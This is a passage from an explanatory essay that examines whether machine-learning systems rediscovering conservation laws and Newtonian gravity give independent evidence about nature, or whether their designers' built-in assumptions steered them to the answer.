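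The first stage was a neural network that computed a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies from the displacement between them. The program added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number for that body to get its acceleration. Training changed the network and the 31 numbers (with the Sun's fixed at 1) until the accelerations matched the data to within about 0.2%.

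In the second stage, the researchers ran symbolic regression on 500 of the network's forces. The search tried over a hundred million formulas. The one that best balanced accuracy and brevity was Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

The adjustable numbers matched the masses with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The error was largest for bodies that barely affect the others, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so one can only infer it from the body's pull on something else. The estimates were poor for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions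 drifted after a few months.

This is an impressive result, but Lemos and colleagues had already supplied much of Newton's theory. They built in his second law by dividing force by mass, and his third law by making the two forces in each pair equal and opposite. They used only relative positions, so the force couldn't depend on where in space the bodies were, and they rotated the data at random so that no direction was special. With these assumptions, the force between two bodies has to act along the line joining them. They needed the data only to find how its strength depends on the distance and the masses.

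Conservation of momentum was also an assumption here. If all forces come in equal and opposite pairs, they sum to zero, so the system's total momentum can't change. The program would have conserved momentum even if it had learned the wrong law of gravity.

The researchers also gave the search the distance as an extra input, which made the formula possible to find. The search could only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and calculating a distance from three coordinates requires a square root.

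The data raise a further doubt because HORIZONS is an ephemeris, a table of calculated positions. No one observed Saturn's moons every half-hour for 33 years, so a model of their motion presumably filled the gaps, and that model would have contained the law of gravity. The paper calls the data observations, but it would be more accurate to say that they come from a human theory that fits the observations extremely well.

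Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they started with some assumptions, and argue that everyone needs some to discover a theory, if only about space and time. Other researchers have since trained general-purpose networks on orbits without building in Newton's laws, which is a harder test.

### A program that defines its own concepts

In all these systems, people decided which quantities the laws would be about. King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could invent concepts its designers didn't specify. Fang, Jian and colleagues made some progress on this in *AI-Newton* (2025). They gave their program 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, including collisions, swinging weights and orbiting bodies. The program received times, positions, distances and spring lengths, all with random errors, and the layout of each experiment, but not mass, energy or force.

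In each round, the program picks an experiment and a few of its existing concepts, favoring choices that have recently produced results or that it has rarely tried. It then looks for combinations that stay constant or equal zero. It removes any law that follows from simpler ones and adds any new conserved quantity to its concepts for later rounds. Harder experiments are introduced only when the easier ones have stopped producing results.

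The program derived mass by hanging balls on a spring. If one ball stretches the spring twice as far as another, the program records that the first has twice as much of some property, and it stores the experiment as the way to measure that property. In some runs it also derived mass from how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. A ball with twice the mass oscillates 0.71 times as fast. The program detected that the two definitions gave the same numbers and kept only one.

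The program built up the concept of energy in stages. In collisions between balls, it found that total kinetic energy is conserved. That law failed when there was a spring, so the program looked for a simple term that would restore it and found the energy stored in the spring. It later added terms for gravity near the ground and between distant bodies. The result is the ordinary law of conservation of energy, with every term twice its textbook value. On average, the program had about 90 concepts and 50 general laws by the end, including Newton's second law.

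The program comes closer to the most demanding grade of agreement described earlier than fitting a formula to one pendulum does, because its concept of energy covers many kinds of system and lets it carry a law from one experiment to the next. Fang and colleagues also ran it ten times and found that the order of discovery varied a lot. Removing some experiments at random delayed the discovery of the important laws but didn't prevent it, so finding mass and energy didn't depend on one particular experiment.

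Fang and colleagues say that the program works "without supervision or prior physical knowledge". That is true of the named concepts, but they had provided a good deal of structure:

- The program could state two kinds of law, that something is conserved or that something equals zero. It was bound to look for conserved quantities.
- It had a ready-made category for fixed properties of an object, into which mass fits.
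- It could take sums over all objects of a kind, as total energy requires, and could calculate how a quantity changes with position, which turns a potential energy into a force.
- Some of the experiments isolated a single effect, although others combined springs, gravity and several balls. Collisions without springs or gravity are ideal for finding kinetic energy, and physics teachers use them for this reason.

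The data also came from Newton's equations, which use the same symbol for the mass that gravity pulls on and the mass that resists acceleration, so the two ways of measuring it had to agree. Physicists had to establish by experiment that the two masses are equal in nature. The ten runs shared all of this, so their agreement is no better evidence about nature than a single run would be.

### Has a machine found a conserved quantity that people had missed?

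Whenever a program rediscovers a known law, its designers could have steered it towards the answer. They usually try several settings, and because they already know the law, they know when to stop. A new conserved quantity would be much better evidence that the method works, because nobody could have steered the program towards it.

The clearest claim of this kind comes from *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants*, the 2023 paper mentioned earlier. It reports 14 conserved quantities for a fluid mechanics model, where experts had known of 12, and three for an atmospheric chemistry model, where they had known of two. Such claims are easy to check by differentiating the formula and seeing whether the result is zero. However, the program started from the models' equations and a list of permitted terms, not from measurements. It found useful mathematical consequences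 of human theories that people had overlooked.

Methods that use data could in principle find laws that aren't already known. Liu and Tegmark suggested trying theirs on voltages recorded from a worm's nerve cells, for which there is no textbook answer.

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of AI's contributions to physics. The examples under new equations include a formula for the concentration of dark matter and formulas for the scattering of particles, but no conserved quantity. There is only a question mark under new mathematical frameworks and symmetry principles. The list is a selection, so there may be other cases.

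Shalyt and colleagues also think the field has been moving away from such discoveries. Early programs searched for explicit laws, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing explicit laws. They blame researchers' incentives and don't think AI has to develop this way. If they are right, the lack of new invariants may be due more to the tasks people have given machines than to limits on what machines can find.

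### Which results are independent?

The table separates what the designers supplied from what the data had to settle.

| System | Data | Supplied by the designers | Settled by the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Lipson | Motion tracking of real devices | Variables, building blocks, a score that suits energy laws, final choice of formula | The form of each device's energy or equation of motion |
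| Liu and Tegmark | Simulated motions | State variables, the assumption that a motion fills its permitted surface | The number of conserved quantities, and 10 of 13 formulas |
| Lu and colleagues | Simulated motions | State variables, their scales, a cut-off, sometimes special features | The number of conserved quantities and their values for each motion |
| Lemos and colleagues | Calculated positions of real bodies | Newton's second and third laws, symmetries, forces between pairs, distance as an input | How gravity depends on mass and distance, and the masses |
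| Fang and colleagues | 46 simulated experiments | Types of object and law, permitted operations, the experiments | Mass, forms of energy, Newton's second law, gravity |

The results from the air tracks and pendulums come closest to independent agreement between a machine and human scientists about nature. The measurements came from real objects, and the program could have returned other formulas, as it did when given data from only fast or only slow motion. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that, given positions and velocities, a search for short formulas finds the energy that physicists use. They don't show that a machine would have chosen those variables or searched for something like energy on its own.

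The solar-system result supports the inverse-square law because the network was free to learn a different dependence on distance. It doesn't independently support the conservation of momentum or Newton's other laws, which the designers built in. How strongly it supports the inverse-square law depends on how much of the data came from observation and how much from the model used to produce the tables.

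The simulated results help us judge the methods, but they aren't independent evidence about nature. If a method finds three conserved quantities under ordinary gravity and two under altered gravity, we have less reason to suspect that it reports three regardless of the data. In the notation of the previous section, this lowers s, the probability that a shared cause forces the answer.

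## Does a general-purpose network find the laws when no physics is built in?

Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity with a network that already contained Newton's second and third laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence and can use any earlier item to do so. It has no built-in laws of motion or concepts of space or force.

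A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on ten million solar systems simulated with Newton's equations. Each system was a sequence of positions, a week or six months apart, which the transformer learned to continue. On systems it hadn't seen, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

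Good predictions don't require Newton's laws. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' motion very well by describing their orbits as ellipses. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains what Newton added: "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks." Vafa and his colleagues therefore gave the transformer new tasks.

### The inductive bias probe

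Their method, an inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalizes from a small dataset. Suppose a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a network has learned to continue lists of its moves. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers randomly label each square 0 or 1, and each list takes the label of the square it ends on. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 labelled lists and have it label others. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

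A network that keeps track of the square will almost always give the same label to two lists that end on the same square, and will often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

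They also tested networks on the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat two different boards as alike when both allowed the same next moves, which were all that training had required them to predict. Learning to predict moves still helped with some new tasks. After fine-tuning, the transformer identified the player with more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that earlier training.

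The labels for the orbits were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which in Newton's theory determine how the planets move next. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were very similar.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. They gave it 1% of the correct force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r². Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and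 three of the five didn't include the distance r.

The control was a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and based its predictions on the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from these predictions in all five samples, so the search itself could find it.

The transformer couldn't have worked out a light planet's mass from its orbit, because the mass cancels out of the planet's own motion, but the force depends on that mass. This could have given the control an unfair advantage. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two correct force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance. The problem doesn't affect the arrows, because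 Vafa and colleagues had scaled them so that the longest in each orbit had length 1.

The results show that the transformer's predictions followed no short law that symbolic regression could find. Vafa and colleagues go too far when they infer that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it was computing a single function. When no short formula fits well, symbolic regression can return a different bad formula for each sample.

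In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly failed to fill in missing forces. The researchers told them the data described a planet but not that the numbers were forces. Newer models may do better, as GPT-6 did on many of Huang and colleagues' altered laws.

### Positions as 7,000 unrelated symbols

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three missing inductive biases. The first is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, or token. The transformer represents each token by 768 numbers, which are random at first. The numbers for neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network has to learn from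 the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues searched the trained network that Vafa's group had released for the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best matched position. The best sum had an R² of about 0.86 on each axis. For bins spread evenly along the axis, the typical error is then about 11 Earth–Sun distances, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. On the resulting map, a circular orbit breaks up into four blurred clouds.

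Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances, so it can't find an inverse-square law. They say it might store positions in a more complicated way, and its accurate predictions suggest that it does. Even so, a learner with no simple way to express distance can't express a law about distance briefly.

To find out when a map emerges, they trained small networks on points from sine waves. The map's error, 1 − R², grew roughly as the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank roughly as the amount of data to the power 1.15. With ten times as many bins, an equally good map would therefore need about 14 times as much data. Reducing the number of bins helped much more than enlarging the network, although very wide bins make the predictions imprecise.

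The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse results than with tokens. Liu and colleagues explain that to predict a whole orbit, the network must use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grow and the simulated planet often falls into the sun or flies away. They supplied the second bias, stability, by adding random errors to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

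### How memory decides between Kepler and Newton

The third bias is temporal locality, a preference for explaining what happens next by what has just happened. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0) whose gravity has strength 1, and we record its position every 0.2 time units. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without a force, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The force moves it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

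A network given 100 past positions can also predict the next one without calculating a force. Three points are enough to determine an ellipse if you know that the star is at one focus, so the network can fit the ellipse and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of memory on simulated planets. They tested how well a weighted sum of each network's internal numbers could reproduce the force on a planet or the dimensions and direction of its elliptical orbit.

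| Quantity | R² with a memory of 2 positions | R² with a memory of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Dimensions and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As memory length increased, the networks' methods gradually became more like Kepler's and less like Newton's. Their predictions of orbits also became more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's method on this task.

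The Keplerian network failed to find forces, but it did very well at finding conserved quantities. The length of a planet's ellipse is equivalent to its energy, as in Lu and colleagues' results, and the ellipse's direction is itself conserved. The length and width together give the third invariant, angular momentum. For the planet in the earlier example, half the length is 1.786 and half the width is 1.604, so the angular momentum is √(1.604²/1.786) = 1.2, as before. A network that encodes the ellipse therefore has all three invariants of the orbit, up to a change of variables.

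The Newtonian network encodes a different invariant, a relation between position and force that is the same at every point of every orbit. The two descriptions make the same predictions for one planet around one star, but they differ when a third body disturbs the orbit, because the planet then no longer follows a fixed ellipse.

Liu and colleagues' task was easier than the original one. Every star had the same gravity, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Finding that force is a much weaker result than finding a law for how force varies with mass. Reading quantities out of a network also has a weakness, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

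### Later experiments

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) demonstrates this weakness. Bao trained three networks on video of a frictionless pendulum, without physical labels, and searched their internal numbers for a quantity that stayed constant during each motion but differed between motions. In all three networks, the best candidate correlated with the pendulum's energy at about 0.97. But the same search produced correlations as high as 0.91 in untrained networks. A frictionless pendulum has essentially one conserved quantity, so a flexible search can find something like the energy in almost any encoding of its motion. Scores in the 0.9s, like those in the table, may therefore mean little by themselves.

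Bao's other controls are more convincing. When he trained the networks on a pendulum with friction, the search found no conserved quantity, so it doesn't find one in every dataset. He also tested whether the energy-like quantity mattered for prediction. It drifted when the networks predicted on their own, and holding it near its starting value reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three networks. Holding randomly chosen quantities constant usually increased the error, although in one network a few of them reduced it more than the energy-like quantity did. This is some evidence that a network with no physics built in can learn an invariant from video, but it comes from a single simple system.

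The closest experiment to a replication of the original result is by Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They also trained a transformer on tokenised orbits with 7,000 bins per axis, but used only 100,000 simulated systems. They then fine-tuned it on 25 correct forces per orbit and scored the directions of its predicted forces against the true ones, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The average score was 0.337, equivalent to every prediction being about 70 degrees off.

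The best of Christou and colleagues' nine variants scored 0.544. It recorded the planet's position relative to its star and learned to predict how its encoding of the planet would change from one moment to the next. These changes helped, but the forces were still inaccurate. The comparison used a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, tested similar biases on small grids like the Game of Life, each with its own rule. Ziming Liu also led the work on Kepler and Newton. The networks saw eight frames of an unfamiliar grid and had to predict the next eight without error. One standard network got 96.3% of the cells right but predicted only 18.9% of the sequences without error. A small transformer managed 25.8%. When Guo and Liu gave the transformer each cell's neighbourhood from the previous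 frame as well as the cell itself, it managed 99.9%.

A somewhat larger transformer reached 85.6% without this help, but even larger ones did worse. Guo and Liu conclude that "Structure buys reliability, not capability". A general-purpose network can sometimes find the rule, but a suitable bias makes success much more likely. However, the rules in their study were all local, so a preference for local rules could never mislead the network.

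### Did the designers supply Newton's answer?

These experiments undermine the simple argument that any network that predicts well enough will find our laws. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted extremely well but showed no sign of Newton's force law. Those who attribute agreement between AI and human science to the networks' designers can also argue that Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's force only by building in part of his theory. They chose a memory of two positions because Newton's equations need exactly two, and they knew to look for a force. A researcher who had never heard of Newton would probably have kept the longer memory, because it predicted better.

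The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* supports a different reading, that the network succeeded because the world is fairly smooth and local. It claims that the biases need little knowledge of the law, but that learning is impossible without them. Smoothness and locality are close to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, because they let a learner describe what happens with fewer separate facts. Neither is specific to gravity, and both could also apply to the weather or the spread of a disease.

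Each reading is partly right, but about different results. Smoothness and stability under noise are very general biases, and the network needed only these to encode the ellipse and its conserved quantities. It needed the shorter memory to encode the force precisely, and the designers took the length of that memory from Newton's theory. The experiments therefore better support the claim that general biases lead to the invariants of an orbit than the claim that they lead to Newton's explanation of it.

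### Why every learner needs a bias

Any learner that succeeds, including Newton, does so only because it has the right bias, so pointing out that a network had the right bias isn't enough to discount its agreement with us. Vafa and colleagues cite David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996), which implies, roughly, that no learning method does better than another on average if any pattern at all could have produced the data.

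For example, suppose a lamp was lit on Monday and Tuesday, and we want to predict whether it will be lit on Wednesday and Thursday. There are four possibilities: it is lit on both days, only on Wednesday, only on Thursday, or on neither. If all four are equally likely, someone who expects the lamp to stay lit will be right on one of the two days on average, and so will someone who expects it to go out. Neither can do better on average unless some possibilities are more likely than others and their expectations happen to match the likelier ones.

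Agreement between unbiased learners is therefore impossible, so it is unreasonable to demand it. To discredit an agreement, a critic has to show that the learners' biases would have led to the same answer even if the world had been different.

### Could the world have selected the shared bias?

A shared bias could reflect the world. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine suggested that evolution favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led them to correct expectations. An animal that saw no connection between one snake and the next would be less likely to survive. Engineers select biases too, by trying many designs and keeping those that work on real data. For example, image-recognition networks usually start by combining neighbouring pixels, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to belong to the same object. If people and machines both expect smoothness because that expectation kept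 succeeding, their shared bias is a sign that the world is smooth.

But selection makes a bias reliable only for the kinds of problems it was selected on. Engineers developed the transformer mainly for language, where a name on the first page can matter on the last. Liu notes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the experiment, that meaning is often spread over a long time, whereas forces act from moment to moment. The transformer's long memory is thus a bias that the world selected, but it led the model away from forces.

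Selection also rewards success at a task, and success may not require knowing the deeper law. Liu points out that anyone can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations, perhaps by continuing a familiar curve. He concludes that different models of the world can work equally well, and that humans in a parallel universe with the same laws might have developed a fundamentally different physics.

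People and machines can also share a blind spot if the same range of experience selected the biases of both. Liu's example is Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², which works well at everyday speeds but gives a value 28% too low at 60% of the speed of light.

A history of selection therefore gives us more reason to trust a finding within the range of conditions where the selection happened, but it doesn't make a machine's agreement with us independent evidence. Unlike the shared cause in the earlier calculation, a bias produced by such selection would lead the machine to report an invariant more often when it was real, so its report is some evidence. But if human discoverers had the same bias, their finding had already benefited from it, and the machine's report adds less than a second independent discovery would.

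### An experiment that would separate the readings

The planets and the grids all obeyed local laws, so these experiments can't show whether a network would drop its preference for locality if the laws were nonlocal. Researchers could test this with altered physics, as long as they didn't set the length of the memory by hand. They could give the network a long memory and impose a small penalty for each step back in time that it uses. They would have to fix the penalty in advance, keep it the same in every world, and keep the noise low, because noise makes a longer memory useful even when the law is local.

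| Simulated world | Positions needed to predict the next one |
|---|---|
| Thick syrup, where a body's velocity depends only on where it is | 1 |
| Newtonian orbits | 2 |
| Delayed gravity, where the pull depends on where the planet was ten steps ago | 11, counting back from the present |

If smoothness and locality are general preferences that succeed because they fit the world, the network should settle on a memory of about one position in the first world, two in the second and eleven in the third, without being told how many to use. It should also encode the force in the Newtonian world. If the earlier agreement with Newton depended on the designers' choice, the network should keep fitting ellipses in the Newtonian world, or settle on the same memory length in all three worlds.

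Liu's blog post suggests another test, which varies the tasks instead of the memory. Fitting ellipses works for a single planet but not for chaotic motion, such as that of three bodies attracting each other, while Newton's laws cover both. Researchers could train one network with a long memory on many such systems and then check whether it represents forces internally. If it did, varied data would have produced the result that designers previously got by shortening the memory. If the network instead learned a separate shortcut for each system, this would support the view that a network agrees with Newton only when its designer already has his theory in mind.

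## Do separately trained systems settle on the same theory?

Liu and colleagues' networks learned theories closer to Kepler's or to Newton's depending on how much memory the researchers gave them. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights also learn different theories. They trained many copies of one network on the same mechanics problems and compared what the copies had learned, looking mainly for Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics, two standard formulations of classical mechanics.

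### Two functions for one motion

For a simple system, the Hamiltonian is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, T + V, and the Lagrangian is the difference, T − V. For the frictionless spring with unit mass and stiffness, these are ½v² + ½x² and ½v² − ½x². At (x, v) = (0.6, 0.8), they equal 0.5 and 0.14. Only the Hamiltonian, which here is the total energy, is conserved.

Physicists can calculate the spring's acceleration from either function. Let S be the function, S_x the rate at which it changes with position, and S_v the rate at which it changes with velocity. Two subscripts mean the rate of change of a rate. The rules are:

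- **Hamiltonian:** acceleration = −S_x, provided that momentum equals velocity, as it does here.
- **Lagrangian:** acceleration = (S_x − S_xv × v) / S_vv.

At (0.6, 0.8), the Hamiltonian has S_x = 0.6, so the acceleration is −0.6. The Lagrangian has S_x = −0.6, S_xv = 0 and S_vv = 1, which also give an acceleration of −0.6.

### A network that can choose its equation

Other researchers had already built networks that learned a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian, but they had fixed in advance the rule for calculating motion from it. Fu and colleagues let their network learn the rule too. The network learns a separate function S for each physical system. A final layer, which all the systems share, calculates many expressions from S and adds them up with adjustable weights to predict the acceleration. The network can therefore use one S for a spring and another for a pendulum, but it has to calculate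 motion from both by the same rule.

The researchers chose the expressions. The layer starts with x, v, S_x and S_v, and can multiply each by up to two factors from a list of six: S_xx, S_vv, S_xv and their inverses. That makes 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 expressions.

One network trained only on the spring predicted the motion accurately but spread its weights over 42 expressions, although −x would have been enough. If S is at most quadratic, its second derivatives are constants, so expressions such as S_xx × x and x/S_vv are all multiples of x. The network can then combine them in infinitely many ways without changing its predictions.

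Adding harder problems removed much of this surplus. In another network, the number of expressions that mattered for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as the researchers added a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, and a spring moving at close to the speed of light. The order of the problems also affected which expressions the networks used. The network that began with the spring kept relying on multiples of x, while networks that began with harder problems relied more on S_x and v. Pickering would expect the problems that physicists happen to study first to influence their later theories in a similar way.

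### What the fifty networks agreed on

Fu and colleagues then trained 50 networks on each of these four systems separately. The networks' weights and functions differed widely. The contours of S were ellipses in some networks and hyperbolas or nearly straight lines in others.

To compare the networks, the researchers recorded how much each expression contributed to the prediction in 512 states. For each network, they then extracted the pattern that accounted for most of the variation in these contributions. The patterns correlated strongly between most pairs of networks, and they concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

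This comparison establishes little more than the lowest grade of agreement, that the networks make the same predictions. An appendix reports that, for these four systems, the shared pattern is mainly the true acceleration. Every accurate network has to output it, so the pattern could appear in all of them whatever functions they had learned. For example, if one network computed −S_x from the spring's Hamiltonian and another computed S_x/S_vv from its Lagrangian, both results would equal −x in every state and so correlate perfectly.

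### From the Hamiltonian to the Lagrangian

Fu and colleagues also examined S directly, approximating each network's S by c₁T + c₂V. They classed a network as Hamiltonian if the coefficients had the same sign and as Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. When they trained networks on only the spring or the pendulum, over 90% came out as Hamiltonian.

They also trained 1,000 networks on a list of systems that grew to six, the last two of which were invented. As the list grew, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. Fewer and fewer stayed accurate at every stage, although some that had failed on an easy system recovered when trained on harder ones.

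The sign test gives every network one of the two labels, even if the network's S resembles neither function. The researchers note that many of the learned functions lie near the border. The label also makes little difference for the spring, the pendulum and the body under gravity. The kinetic energy is ½v² in all three, so the predictions stay the same if you reverse the signs of both V in S and the weight on S_x.

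The difference matters at high speeds. Suppose the weight on the spring is at x = 0.6 and moving at 60% of the speed of light, in units that make the mass, the stiffness and the speed of light all equal to 1. Its true acceleration is −0.6 × (1 − 0.6²)^1.5 = −0.307. The energy is 1/√(1 − v²) + ½x², so the Hamiltonian rule gives −0.6, almost twice the correct size. This is the rate at which momentum changes, which differs from the acceleration because momentum no longer equals velocity at this speed. The Lagrangian is −√(1 − v²) − ½x², with S_x = −0.6 and S_vv = 1.953, so the Lagrangian rule gives −0.6/1.953 = −0.307.

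The networks received velocities, not momenta, so the Lagrangian rule could work on the later systems where the Hamiltonian rule couldn't. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates "forbid" an accurate Hamiltonian theory and say the shift is therefore unsurprising. But this doesn't fully explain the shift, which began with the gravity problem, where momentum still equals velocity and both rules work.

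The list of expressions also put the energy at a disadvantage. In one dimension, conservation of energy determines the acceleration whenever the weight is moving, because it implies that the acceleration equals −v × S_x/S_v. In the example this is −0.6 × 0.6/1.172, again −0.307. But the network could divide only by second derivatives, such as S_vv, and not by S_v, so it could not use this rule exactly.

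For each network that remained accurate, the researchers checked how well combinations of its expressions could reproduce each theory's rule. The table gives the R² of these fits, including one for a double pendulum.

| System | Fit to the Lagrangian rule | Fit to the Hamiltonian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spring at high speed | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
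| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The Lagrangian fits better in every case, but the difference is negligible for the high-speed spring. The fits had 172 adjustable coefficients for each target term, which makes a high score easier to reach. However, similar fits to two randomly chosen expressions usually failed.

People steered the networks in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* towards the Lagrangian formulation by supplying velocities and the 172 expressions. In a summary of the paper, the researchers' institute claims that nobody steered them and concludes that the formulation is "not merely a human convention". All the networks also had the same design, so any bias in it could have affected them all. In preliminary trials, larger networks agreed more, while networks of other kinds were much less stable to train.

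### Variables that nobody recognised

All of these networks received positions and velocities. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted a program to find its own variables from video.

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, describes the method. One frame of a swinging pendulum contains 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, but the pendulum's state requires only an angle and a rate of turning. Since one frame can't show motion, the program takes two consecutive frames and learns to predict the next two. It must pass the information through a much shorter list of numbers, so it discards most of the detail in the frames.

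The program then counts neighbours to estimate how many independent variables the list contains. Doubling the distance from a point multiplies the number of neighbours within that distance by roughly 2 if the points lie along a curve, 4 if they lie on a surface, and 16 if they fill a four-dimensional space. Finally, a second network compresses the list to the estimated number of variables.

A double pendulum has four state variables: the angle and rotation speed of each arm. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program's estimate was 4.7. Chen and colleagues rounded its estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave the correct 4. Ordinary rounding would have given 5, so the correct answer depended on a human idea about mechanics.

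Two of the program's four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found a different set of variables, though always the same number. Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, compared this to meeting aliens who describe the universe differently. Columbia Engineering announced the discovery of "alternative physics".

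That is an overstatement, because the program had found new variables but no new laws. The unfamiliar variables could also be translated into familiar ones, at least roughly. When Chen and colleagues trained a small network on labelled examples, it recovered both arms' angles from the four variables with errors of about 10 degrees, and the rates of turning and the energy with some error. The variables therefore contained information about angles and velocities, but it was mixed together so that no single variable revealed it. Kramer's *Learning state variables for physical systems* adds that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to give them a meaning.

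Chen and colleagues also mention that people could describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energies instead of its angle and rate of turning. This description would lose information. For the spring, the states (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) all have a kinetic energy of 0.32 and a potential energy of 0.18, so the energies don't show which side the weight is on or which way it is moving.

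### Is at least the number of variables stable?

Lipson later returned to the same videos with other colleagues. Zhang and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, reran the original method and compared it with a new one that favours smoothly changing variables. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LyTimeT*, tried a third method, based on a transformer.

| System | Known number | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and Lipson, original method | Zhang and Lipson, new method | Yu and colleagues |
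|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7, rounded to 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 | 6.02 |
| Air dancer (an inflatable figure) | Unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 | 8.05 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 | 7.99 |
| Flames | Unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 | 24.32 |

The two newer methods agree closely with each other and with the known answers for the pendulums. For the systems without a known answer, the estimates differ by a factor of two or three. Even the original method gave very different numbers when Zhang and Lipson reran it, although repeated runs within each study were close. Repeated runs on one set-up are therefore a poor test of whether a program's answer depends on the set-up.

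Yu and colleagues treat the original counts of 8, 8 and 24 as the truth and their own close results as a success. But those counts were a program's estimates, which nobody had been able to check. A flame has an enormous number of moving parts, so the number of variables probably depends on how much detail you want to predict.

### Making the variables look like ours

Zhang and Lipson found that the original program's variables often jumped between consecutive frames of a pendulum video, even though the pendulum moved smoothly. They added a training penalty for sudden changes in the variables, and the new variables followed the angle and the rate of turning much more closely. For a single pendulum, symbolic regression could express the new variables in terms of the human variables with an average squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.34 for the original method.

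The new variables still weren't the ones in textbooks. For example, one combined several sines of the angle. The researchers also say they chose the penalty settings because these produced "meaningful state variables", so they tuned the method towards results they could recognise. Yu and colleagues went further and kept the variables that best matched known human quantities. Selecting variables this way makes agreement with human science unsurprising.

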